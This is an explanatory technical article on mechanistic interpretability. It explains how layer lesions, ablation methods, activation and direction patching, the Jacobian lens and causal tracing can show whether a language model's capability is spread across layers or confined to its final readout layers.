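# Layer Lesions and Restricted Patching: Testing Whether a Language Model's Capability Is Spread Across Layers or Confined to the Final Readout

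## Layers, the residual stream and the question being tested

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every entry in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute those scores by passing the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer these networks. Its researchers try to find where in the stack a model does a particular task, such as recalling which city a monument stands in or finishing a rhyme. They disable a layer, or overwrite its activity with activity from a different run, and see how the output changes.

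Such experiments can help decide whether a capability depends on computation in layers throughout the model or on a correction in the last few layers, where the scores take their final form. The two cases look identical in the model's outputs and can look alike in its internal activity too. Understanding why requires some background on how the model is structured.

### From a prompt to the next token

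A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for interpretability, gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model maintains one long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. At the bottom of the stack of layers, this vector encodes little more than the token's identity.

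Every layer then adds to it twice. The attention part, made up of several heads working in parallel, brings in information from the residual streams of earlier positions, never later ones. The MLP, a feed-forward block, works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, here with simpler symbols:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

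The vector $h_\ell$ is the *state* after layer $\ell$ at one position. The terms $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are *writes*, the amounts that attention and the MLP add. Since layers change the stream only by adding to it, the state at any depth is the original embedding plus every write so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account on this fact. A layer's write stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. So the state after layer 40 includes the writes of forty layers, while a write at layer 40 comes from that layer alone, though the layer computed it from everything below.

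After the last layer $L$ comes the final step of the readout, which turns the state into scores called logits, one per vocabulary entry:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

Here LN is a normalisation that rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the output, or unembedding, matrix, with one row for each token. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but the token after the prompt is predicted from the last position only. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this is also the only position with access to the whole prompt. Anything the model computes at the word "Colosseum" can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries it to the last position.

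To measure an effect on the answer, experimenters usually compare two candidate tokens. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the logit difference is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If $u$ stands for the row of $W_U$ for "Rome" minus the row for "Paris", then, leaving the normalisation aside,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx u\cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u\cdot(a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

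Each write therefore changes the logit difference directly by its own amount, in addition to any effect it has through later layers. Changes in probability are less consistent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. But the logit difference can mislead when an intervention merely breaks the model. This flattens all the logits, so if the model had strongly favoured the wrong city, the difference will seem to improve. Looking at the two logits separately guards against this.

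### Lesions and patches

A lesion, or ablation, removes a contribution. In the simplest version, the experimenter runs the prompt with one layer's writes set to zero, so that the state passes the layer unchanged, and records how far the logit difference falls. Other substitutes for zero are possible. Lesions are imprecise because a model's activity can encode several things at once. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the activity behind "The Colosseum is in" encodes that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the text states a fact about a location. Damage to any of these may spoil the answer, and the experimenter can't tell from the drop which one was damaged.

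Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an activation in one run, the recipient, with the activation from another run, the donor. Lincroft and colleagues use a donor prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a recipient prompt about the Colosseum. They record the donor's state at the token "Tower" after layer 20, insert it into the recipient at the same layer, and let the remaining layers run. The recipient, which had predicted "Rome", now predicts "Paris". Because the prompts differ in the landmark and little else, the patch tests for information about the landmark. An Italian donor prompt about the Colosseum ("Il Colosseo è dentro") would test for information about the language instead.

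The Eiffel Tower patch shows that the state at that site contained enough information to redirect the answer. Layer 20 may not have produced that information, since the state also includes what earlier layers wrote there.

### Four ways to organise a capability

Some dependence on early layers is trivial. If no attention layer moved information to the last position, the model could not answer any question about the Colosseum. The useful question is about the part of the computation that separates having the capability from lacking it. That part might take any of four forms.

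If the capability is **confined to the final layers**, the earlier layers run as they would without it, and the last few layers correct the result. For example, in a model trained to answer in capitals, the lower and middle layers could favor "Rome" exactly as before, and the top two layers could then raise the score of "ROME" above that of "Rome".

A capability is **additive across layers** if many layers each raise the right answer's score a little, and each would raise it by the same amount whatever the other layers did.

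Two or more components can be **redundant copies**, each able to supply the answer alone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. They also mention backup heads, which are attention heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when a lesion disables the head that usually performs it.

**A serial chain.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so the chain works only if every step does, like an AND gate. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model first combines "Jordan" with "Michael". MLPs at that position then retrieve facts about him, such as "basketball" and "Chicago", before the prompt mentions a sport. Attention later moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026)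 reports an intervention on one step in such a chain. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, although the prompt names neither animal.

People tend to call a capability "distributed" if it is additive, redundant or serial. The word is accurate, because components at several depths take part in each case, but it obscures the differences that matter most in an experiment. Removing one layer of an additive capability lowers performance a little. Removing one of two redundant copies may change nothing, which can lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the layer is irrelevant. Removing one step of a serial capability eliminates all of it, which can lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that the capability is located in that layer. Someone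 who knows only that a capability is "distributed" can't predict which of these results to expect, or whether removing one layer would be enough to eliminate the capability.

For two layers there is an exact way to state the difference between independent and dependent work. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, write $g_i(h)$ for everything layer $i$ adds to a state $h$, and consider a later layer $j$. The part of $j$'s write that exists only because $i$ acted first is

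$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

If $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, layer $j$ writes the same thing with or without layer $i$, and the two are additive. In a chain, $\delta_{ij}$ is large because $j$ depends on what $i$ writes. It is also non-zero when $j$ is a backup that writes only if $i$ fails, but then the presence of $i$ suppresses $j$'s contribution instead of enabling it. Telling a chain from a backup therefore requires looking at the direction of $\delta_{ij}$ as well as its size.

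Kim and Lim extended the quantity to groups of up to six adjacent layers and followed it through the training of seven open models. They express the joint part relative to the size of what the last layer in the group writes. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the figure for six layers rose from 0.02 at initialisation to 0.98 at the final checkpoint they used. The figure is not a share of the write, since it reached 1.40 in a larger Pythia model, but it rose in every model and for every group size they measured. In every case, subtracting the joint part from the stream also damaged predictions more than subtracting a random vector of equal length. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the layers of a trained model make small, independent refinements. However, the measurements are averages over encyclopedia text and don't show how any particular capability works, so a model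 whose layers mostly build on one another could still handle capital letters in its last two layers.

### Sensory, workspace and motor layers

There is evidence that the top layers differ in kind from the rest, which makes the idea of a capability confined to them more interesting. The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which Nanda reviewed. Working mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they divide the layers into an early "sensory" band, a long "workspace" band and a short "motor" band at the end. They number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100, and place the workspace between roughly L38 and L92.

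Their instrument is the Jacobian lens. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the output matrix directly to the state at a middle layer, as if the model had to answer there and then. That assumes that a direction in the vector means the same thing at every depth. The Jacobian lens estimates the translation. It asks how a tiny change in the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final-layer state at that position and all later ones ($t'$), and averages the answer over positions and a thousand prompts:

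$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the state would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over contexts. Each token has a lens vector at each layer, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the tool reduces to the logit lens.

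One example in the paper illustrates the motor layers. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" of "crookedly", "orange" is the top token in the lens readout over a range of layers. In the final layers, "orange" disappears and the readout switches to "edly", the next token the model will write.

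The division into bands rests on five measures, all taken across many texts or over the full set of lens vectors.

| Measure | Sensory layers | Workspace layers | Motor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the sets of lens vectors at different layers | One block of similar layers | A second, long block | A third, small block |
| Next-token accuracy: how often the top lens tokens include the model's actual prediction | Near zero | Slow rise | Steep jump |
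| Excess kurtosis: how sharply the readout peaks on a few tokens | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Autocorrelation: how often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls back towards chance |
| Dimensionality: share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors need | Small | Much larger | Rises again, less sharply |

The last three rows together describe middle layers whose content is specific, persists from word to word and uses much of the available space. In the final layers, the content becomes local to each position and aligns with the next token.

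The boundary at L92 is uncertain. Gurnee and colleagues warn that all these measures derive from the lens and that the bands might be artefacts of it. Part of the late pattern is close to guaranteed, because $J_\ell$ approaches the identity near the top and lens vectors there have to encode the next token. In one check that didn't use the lens, they fed the model blends of two country names and measured, layer by layer, how close the state was to either pure case. In early layers the state followed the proportions of the blend, but from about L38 it switched abruptly to one country or the other. This supports the start of the workspace but doesn't test its end. They also report only 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, so just two fall beyond L92. They add that this spacing makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that in some models the transitions are gradual.

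Results on other models are mixed. Nanda, with two junior colleagues, reproduced findings from the paper on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found workspace-like bands in two models that run the same layers repeatedly, but they caution that apparent trends across depth can come from how an experimenter fits the lens. On the much smaller GPT-2, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. Its author is a self-described beginner who used 60 test prompts, so this is weak evidence against the lens in general, but it is a reason to check the percentages before applying them to a small model. Separate research reached a similar view of the last layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises a 2024 investigation of several model families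 that identified four phases, the last of them "residual sharpening", in which the model suppresses irrelevant features to settle its prediction.

### An effect seen only in the motor layers

Suppose a researcher patches one layer's writes at a time and the logit difference moves only for layers beyond L92. This would not show that the capability is located in those layers. They carry the token about to be output, so any capability that changes the answer will affect them, including one whose computation finished at L60. For example, a motor layer that receives a state already favouring "Rome" may write still more of "Rome", and transplanting this write will shift the answer even though the layer only amplified an earlier result. The lack of effect from patching lower layers also proves little if redundant copies compensated for the patched layer.

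The problem is plainer with state patches. Replacing the whole state at the last position after the final layer always succeeds, because it makes the recipient's logits identical to the donor's for any capability, however it is organised. To count a motor-layer effect as evidence of a late correction, the researcher has to show that the state entering those layers did not already determine the answer.

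## Choosing what to replace and what to put in its place

To disable layer 40, a researcher has to decide whether to overwrite the whole state or only what the layer adds, what to put in its place, which tokens and which run to change, and how to score the output. Two people can make these choices differently on the same model and reach opposite conclusions about where a capability lies. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching, and the details vary greatly between the studies that use them, so the name alone doesn't specify the experiment.

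### The whole state or one layer's write

Write $w_\ell = a_\ell + m_\ell$ for everything layer $\ell$ adds at one position. Because the state is a running sum of these writes, a state patch at layer $k$, which swaps the recipient's state (R) for the donor's (D), changes the stream by

$$h_k^{D}-h_k^{R} = (h_0^{D}-h_0^{R}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\big(w_\ell^{D}-w_\ell^{R}\big)$$

Every layer up to $k$ has a term in this sum. Suppose layer 12 writes the fact that decides between "Rome" and "Paris", and no later layer erases it. A state patch at layer 40 will then change the answer even if layer 40 does nothing for the task. State patches therefore show whether the information has reached a position by a given depth, but not which layer put it there.

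A write patch replaces a single term, so the new state is $h_{k-1}^{R} + w_k^{D}$. This is a fairer test of layer $k$, but it can still overstate the layer's contribution, because the write may only amplify a result that lower layers produced in the donor run, as in the motor-layer example.

Researchers also have to read and overwrite the same quantity. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes two ways common software can cause a mismatch. For the Pythia models, the last entry in the standard list of hidden states is the vector after the final normalisation, not the state that leaves the last layer. In Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running memory, each block returns its own output and the stream separately, and that stream is one block out of date. The mismatch is 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. Such errors do the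 most harm in the top layers, where a claim about a late correction has to be tested.

### What a lesion leaves behind

A lesion must replace the write with some other value. In the table, $A(x)$ is the component's value on prompt $x$, and $X'$ is another prompt drawn at random.

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing of the write; the state passes through unchanged |
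| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Whatever the component writes on average |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | A realistic write that belongs to a different prompt |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with the key detail changed | Everything the two prompts share |
| Optimal | The constant $a^*$ that keeps the outputs closest to the original | The least harmful write that is the same for every prompt |

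Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later layers need. *Spoofing* adds information, so later layers may treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed. If a layer writes roughly the same large vector on every prompt, later layers have adapted to it, so even replacing the layer's output with zero creates an abnormal state. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, includes a similar warning about zero ablation.

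Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's own proposal. With $\mathcal{M}(x)$ for the model's normal output, $\mathcal{M}_A(x,a)$ for its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(X,a),\,\mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

In practice, $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage on average, is found by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and that can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. Since $a^*$ holds no information about the individual prompt, it deletes as much of that information as zero does. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

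In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2 small, the extra damage was most of the total. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

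Mean and optimal ablation can miss a late correction that is the same on every prompt. Suppose the top two layers of the model trained to answer in capitals always add the same push towards capitals. The average of their writes contains that push, so after mean ablation the model would still answer "ROME", and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the top layers don't matter. Optimal ablation would also keep the push, because it uses the constant that best preserves the output. To remove the push, mean ablation has to use an average from runs without the behaviour, such as the same prompts run through the model before that training.

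### A comparison on a model with known wiring

In most models nobody knows what a lesion should damage, so it is hard to tell which method gives the right result. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, avoided this problem by building a small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose internal routes they could list in full. One module reads records of who holds each object, another reads records of where each person is, and the two can exchange information only through a shared broadcast. Composition questions, such as "Where is the football?", need both sets of records, while local questions, such as "Where is Jeff?", need only one. Cutting the broadcast should therefore impair the model's answers to composition questions but not to local ones.

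He and Wu cut the broadcast in three ways in each of four trained models. They set it to zero, replaced it with an average from other inputs, or replaced it with the broadcast from one other input chosen at random. The intact models correctly answered between 332 and 404 of 512 composition questions. After the lesion, they correctly answered between 108 and 140 with all three methods. All three also produced the deficit on a new set of questions.

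The methods gave different results on local questions. Zero and mean ablation had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from 14 fewer correct answers to 17 more. Resampling reduced the number of correct answers by between 8 and 76. The model can answer local questions without the broadcast, so these losses must come from the foreign content that resampling inserted. A researcher who had used only resampling would have wrongly concluded that the model needs the broadcast for these questions.

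Even the composition deficit is larger than the missing information explains. He and Wu calculated that an ideal guesser with access only to the answering module's records would get 238 or 271 of the 512 questions right, depending on the question set. The lesioned models got 98 to 163 fewer right than that. He and Wu conclude that training determines how heavily a model depends on its broadcast. The shortfall also means that the size of a drop is a poor measure of how much information a component supplied, because a model that always had the broadcast in training was never trained to guess well without it.

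### Removing one direction

A layer's write encodes many things at once, so researchers often target one direction in it. If $v$ is a vector of length one, deleting that direction from a state $h$ gives

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

and patching it from a donor gives

$$h'_R = h_R + (h_D\cdot v - h_R\cdot v)\,v$$

The direction often comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the state. Researchers usually delete the probe's direction and measure how much performance drops. The size of the drop supposedly shows whether the model needed the property.

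Both readings assume that the deletion removed the property. Jiang tested this by training a new probe on the altered states. The models were small networks performing tasks with exact answers, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. On the bracket task, a probe on a transformer's first layer scored 1.000 before the deletion, and a new probe scored 1.000 after it. On the odd-or-even task, the scores for a Mamba model were 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of 60 such runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

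A two-coordinate example shows why. Suppose the state records the same fact $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. If the model's later layers also read the first coordinate, the task fails even though the state still contains $y$. If they read only the second, the deletion doesn't affect the task, even though the model depends on $y$.

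To make a better lesion, researchers train a probe, delete its direction, and repeat on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. The earlier null results came from an incomplete lesion, which deleted only one direction. For the odd-or-even task and a task on permutations, Jiang found that deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Deleting the full set of directions found this way removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

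In the larger pretrained models, the method reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang's budget of directions ran out, and a linear probe can't detect a property that the model encodes nonlinearly. A report of a lesion should therefore give the new probe's accuracy next to the drop in performance. The same check is useful for whole writes, because setting layer 30's write to zero doesn't remove what layers 1 to 29 have already put in the stream.

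### Patches that create the effect they measure

A researcher can search for a direction whose patch has the desired effect on the output, instead of taking one from a probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction that works in a part of the model that plays no role in the task.

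Three hidden units are enough to show how. For an input $x$ they take the values $(x,0,x)$, and the output adds them up with weights $(0,2,1)$, so the output equals $x$. The first unit holds $x$ but has no connection to the output. The second has a strong connection but is always zero, which Makelov and colleagues call *dormant*. The third does all the work. Now patch from a donor with $x=5$ into a recipient with $x=1$, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$:

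$$(1,0,1)+\tfrac{5-1}{2}\,(1,1,0)=(3,2,1),\qquad 0\cdot 3+2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1=5$$

The output is 5, as if the patch had replaced the model's own copy of $x$, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from a unit that doesn't affect the output and used it to activate a unit that is normally inactive. Replacing the first two units completely gives $(5,0,1)$ and an output of 1, so patching the whole pair has no effect on the output, even though patching one direction within it appears to work perfectly.

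Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, in the layer 8 MLP, which had a negligible role in an earlier analysis of the indirect object task. Using DAS, they still found a direction among its hidden units that seemed to encode the order of the two names. They expect similar directions in any MLP that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream, partly because an MLP's output matrix ignores many directions in its wide hidden layer. If they are right, a researcher running this search at every depth could find the same capability almost everywhere and mistake a local mechanism for a distributed one. They consider patches on the residual stream less prone to this problem.

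Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks represent information, and that Makelov and colleagues' test for them is faulty. The test removes the part of a direction that the output weights map to zero, patches along the remainder, and classes the direction as illusory if the effect shrinks. Wu and colleagues apply it to the third unit, which is the one the network uses to compute its output. The remainder is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and the patch now yields 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classes this unit's direction as illusory.

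That result depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length one, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' code. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but with rescaling the patched state is $(1,\,1.6,\,1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction passes too, because its remainder points the same way. The three-unit example therefore can't show whether the test is sound.

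The experimental objections are stronger. The directions in the MLP layers changed the answer as predicted in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction may only have forced one particular answer. A learned direction should work on prompts outside its training set, and it should change answers as well as scores. Patching the whole component is also worthwhile, because an effect that appears only when a single direction is patched needs explaining.

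Wu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 show how state and write patches can be used together. They searched for a single direction encoding name order at each of several sites at the last token. Patching along that direction gave the predicted answer in about 11% of cases in the state entering layer 8 and about 69% in the state leaving it. The same kind of patch gave the predicted answer in 48% of cases for the layer's attention write and 0% for its MLP write. The state results place the information's arrival between the layer's input and output, and the write results indicate that most of it comes from attention.

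### Restoring or corrupting

Patching experiments need a clean run, in which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted run, in which it doesn't. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests *sufficiency*, which is whether that activity restores the behaviour given the rest of the corrupted run. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests *necessity*, which is whether the behaviour survives without the original activity. Lesions also test necessity, but they use a cruder replacement.

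Restoring and corrupting activations can give completely different results. If two layers hold redundant copies of the answer, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting either one alone changes nothing. If the answer needs two separate inputs, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring one alone does not bring it back. Lincroft and colleagues write that when a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. This is too strong, since the patched site may hold one of two inputs that the model needs together.

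He and Wu tested whether one mechanism was both necessary and sufficient for a change in output. They transplanted a message from a donor input into the broadcast, which changed the records that the answering module looked up and so changed its answer. With the transplant still in place, they restored the module's original memory queries, and the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The altered queries were therefore necessary for the change. Installing only the altered queries in an otherwise untouched run reproduced the transplant's output, again in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the queries were also sufficient.

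Patching can show that a layer is sufficient only given what the two runs already share. In the patch from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum, a layer that supplies only the language or the sentence structure will look irrelevant because both runs have these in common. To isolate what separates having a capability from lacking it, researchers should use a corrupted run that lacks the capability but otherwise matches the clean run.

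Current practice goes back to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, in which Zhang and Nanda showed that the corruption method and the metric can both change which components look important. They recommended swapping a few words of the prompt instead of adding random noise to the activity, because noise can push the model into states it never normally enters. Their experiments covered only the restoring direction. Heimersheim and Nanda also favoured matched prompts. Li and Janson object that someone has to invent a suitable pair of prompts for every task, that some tasks may not allow one, and that whatever the two prompts share can still help the model reach the answer.

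The choice of donor can also show whether a component computes an answer or passes it on. One of He and Wu's examples again asks where the football is. In the recipient input, Jeff is holding the ball in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor input, Bill is the one holding it, and he is in the kitchen. After the donor's message is transplanted, the answer "room" would mean that the receiving module did not use the message. "Kitchen" would mean that it relayed an answer already in the message, and "hospital" that it took Bill's name from the message and looked up his location in its own records. An ordinary donor, in which Bill is also in the hospital, can't distinguish the last two cases because both would produce "hospital".

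He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. The ordinary patch always changed both models' answers to the donor's. In a test with three distinct answers, one model relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other looked up its own records in all 512. The same design could show whether the last layers of a language model receive a finished answer or still have to compute it.

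### Token positions

A site is a combination of a layer and a token position. Attention brings information about the Colosseum to the last position only partway through the layers, so a researcher who patches only that position will find no effect in the lower layers and a sudden effect higher up. This will happen even if the model did most of the processing in early layers at the word "Colosseum". Patching only the last position therefore favours the conclusion that a capability depends on late layers.

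If a patch replaces the whole state at every position, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run. The output then matches the donor's whichever layer is patched, so the test can't distinguish between layers. Lesioning a layer's writes avoids this problem, but the experimenter must still choose which positions to lesion. A lesion at only the last token leaves intact what the layer wrote at earlier tokens, and attention in later layers may still carry that information to the last token.

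The two prompts also have to line up token by token. If one landmark takes four tokens and the other two, every later word shifts by two positions, and a patch at position 9 may copy the activity for "is" onto "in". *reward-lens* handles pairs of unequal length by cutting the donor to the recipient's length and copying position by position. This works until the texts diverge, after which the same position can hold unrelated words.

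The model runs again for each token it produces, so an experimenter must also choose which tokens of a longer answer to ablate. When He and Wu applied mean ablation only on the first token of the answer, the model's confidence fell but its answers stayed the same. Ablating the broadcast throughout the answer produced the large losses described earlier.

### Scoring the result

Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that a patch closes:

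$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and a patch raises it to 2. Recovery is $(2-(-1))/(3-(-1)) = 0.75$. For the corrupting direction, the measure is the share of the gap lost, (clean − patched) divided by (clean − corrupted). Either figure can fall below 0 or above 1, because a patch can overshoot the clean run or push the answer further the wrong way. When the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, a small change can produce a very large ratio.

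The same patch gets a different score on other metrics. The table uses the same clean and corrupted values, and for simplicity we assume that the two cities share all the probability.

| Patched logit difference | Recovery in logit difference | Recovery in probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Paris |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.41 | Rome |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Rome |

The logit difference hardly changes between the first two rows, yet accuracy goes from 0 to 1. Accuracy then stays the same between the last two rows, even though the logit difference rises a lot. In a sweep over layers, accuracy can therefore make a gradual build-up look like a sudden step at the one layer where the answer flips.

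The logit difference can also overstate how much an intervention changes the model's answers. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and an intervention lowers it to 0.5025. That removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. In the disputed MLP experiment, one patch similarly removed 46.7% of the logit difference but produced the predicted answer in only 4.2% of cases.

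## Sweeping one layer at a time

A single-layer sweep repeats the same intervention at every depth and plots the score against the layer number. The researcher first runs the clean and corrupted prompts, saves the activity from both, and checks that the score separates them. They then rerun the corrupted prompt once per layer, each time substituting clean activity at a single site, and calculate recovery. A 40-layer model needs 40 runs for each prompt pair and token position, and each point on the curve averages over many pairs. A lesion sweep instead starts from the clean prompt, removes or replaces one layer's write at a time, and records how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores disappears.

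### Reading the curve

State patches and write patches produce different curves from the same model. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical ten-layer model and two prompts whose difference reaches the last position only through the layers in the first column. Every intervention acts at the last position. The middle columns give recovery, and the right-hand column gives the share of the gap lost.

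| Layers that do the work | Restoring the state after one layer | Restoring one layer's write | Corrupting one layer's write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 alone | 0 up to layer 9, then 1 | 1 at layer 10, 0 elsewhere | 1 at layer 10, 0 elsewhere |
| All ten, equally and additively | Rises by 0.1 per layer | 0.1 at every layer | 0.1 at every layer |
| Layers 3 and 7, as redundant copies | 0 up to layer 2, then 1 | 1 at layers 3 and 7 | 0 everywhere |
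| Layer 7, using what layer 3 wrote | 0 up to layer 2, then 1 | 1 at layers 3 and 7 | 1 at layers 3 and 7 |

The state curve shows when enough information to settle the answer has reached the position. In the additive row, each step in the curve equals that layer's own contribution, but this isn't true in general. In the bottom row, the answer depends on layer 7, but the state curve has no step there because layer 7 runs normally on the restored state.

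A state sweep can miss a late correction in the same way. Suppose a prompt asks for an answer in capitals, layer 3 copies that request to the last position, and nothing acts on it until layer 10, the top layer. Restoring the state after layer 3 recovers the capitals completely, so the curve rises early even though layer 10 makes the correction. An early rise in a state sweep is therefore weak evidence against a late correction unless a lesion sweep supports the same conclusion.

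Restoring single writes produces the same curve whether the layers hold redundant copies or form a serial chain. Corrupting single writes produces different curves for the two cases, which is a good reason to run both sweeps.

State curves at earlier positions usually fall with depth instead. At the word "Colosseum", a clean state restores "Rome" in the lower layers, but recovery falls once attention has copied the relevant information to later positions, even if the state at "Colosseum" still contains it.

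### Causal tracing

The best-known sweep is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to look for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenters reset the state at one token and one layer to its clean value and let the rest of the model continue. With $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,\ell,t}$ for the probability of "Seattle" in the three runs, they define

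$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*,\qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\ell,t} - P_*$$

The second divided by the first is recovery, measured in probability.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Indirect effects were large in two regions. One was in the last layers at the last token, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. The other, an early site they presented as the discovery, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state there after layer 15 of 48 gave an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, or 47% of the average total effect.

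To find out where that information came from, they also restored the MLP and attention writes separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP writes and 1.6 for attention writes. These figures are not the effects of single layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which applied Meng and colleagues' code to another model, GPT-J, restored MLP or attention output in runs of ten layers, but restored the full state at only one layer at a time. A peak in a curve for MLP or attention output therefore measures the combined effect of ten neighbouring writes, and doesn't show whether one of them produced all of it or each contributed a little.

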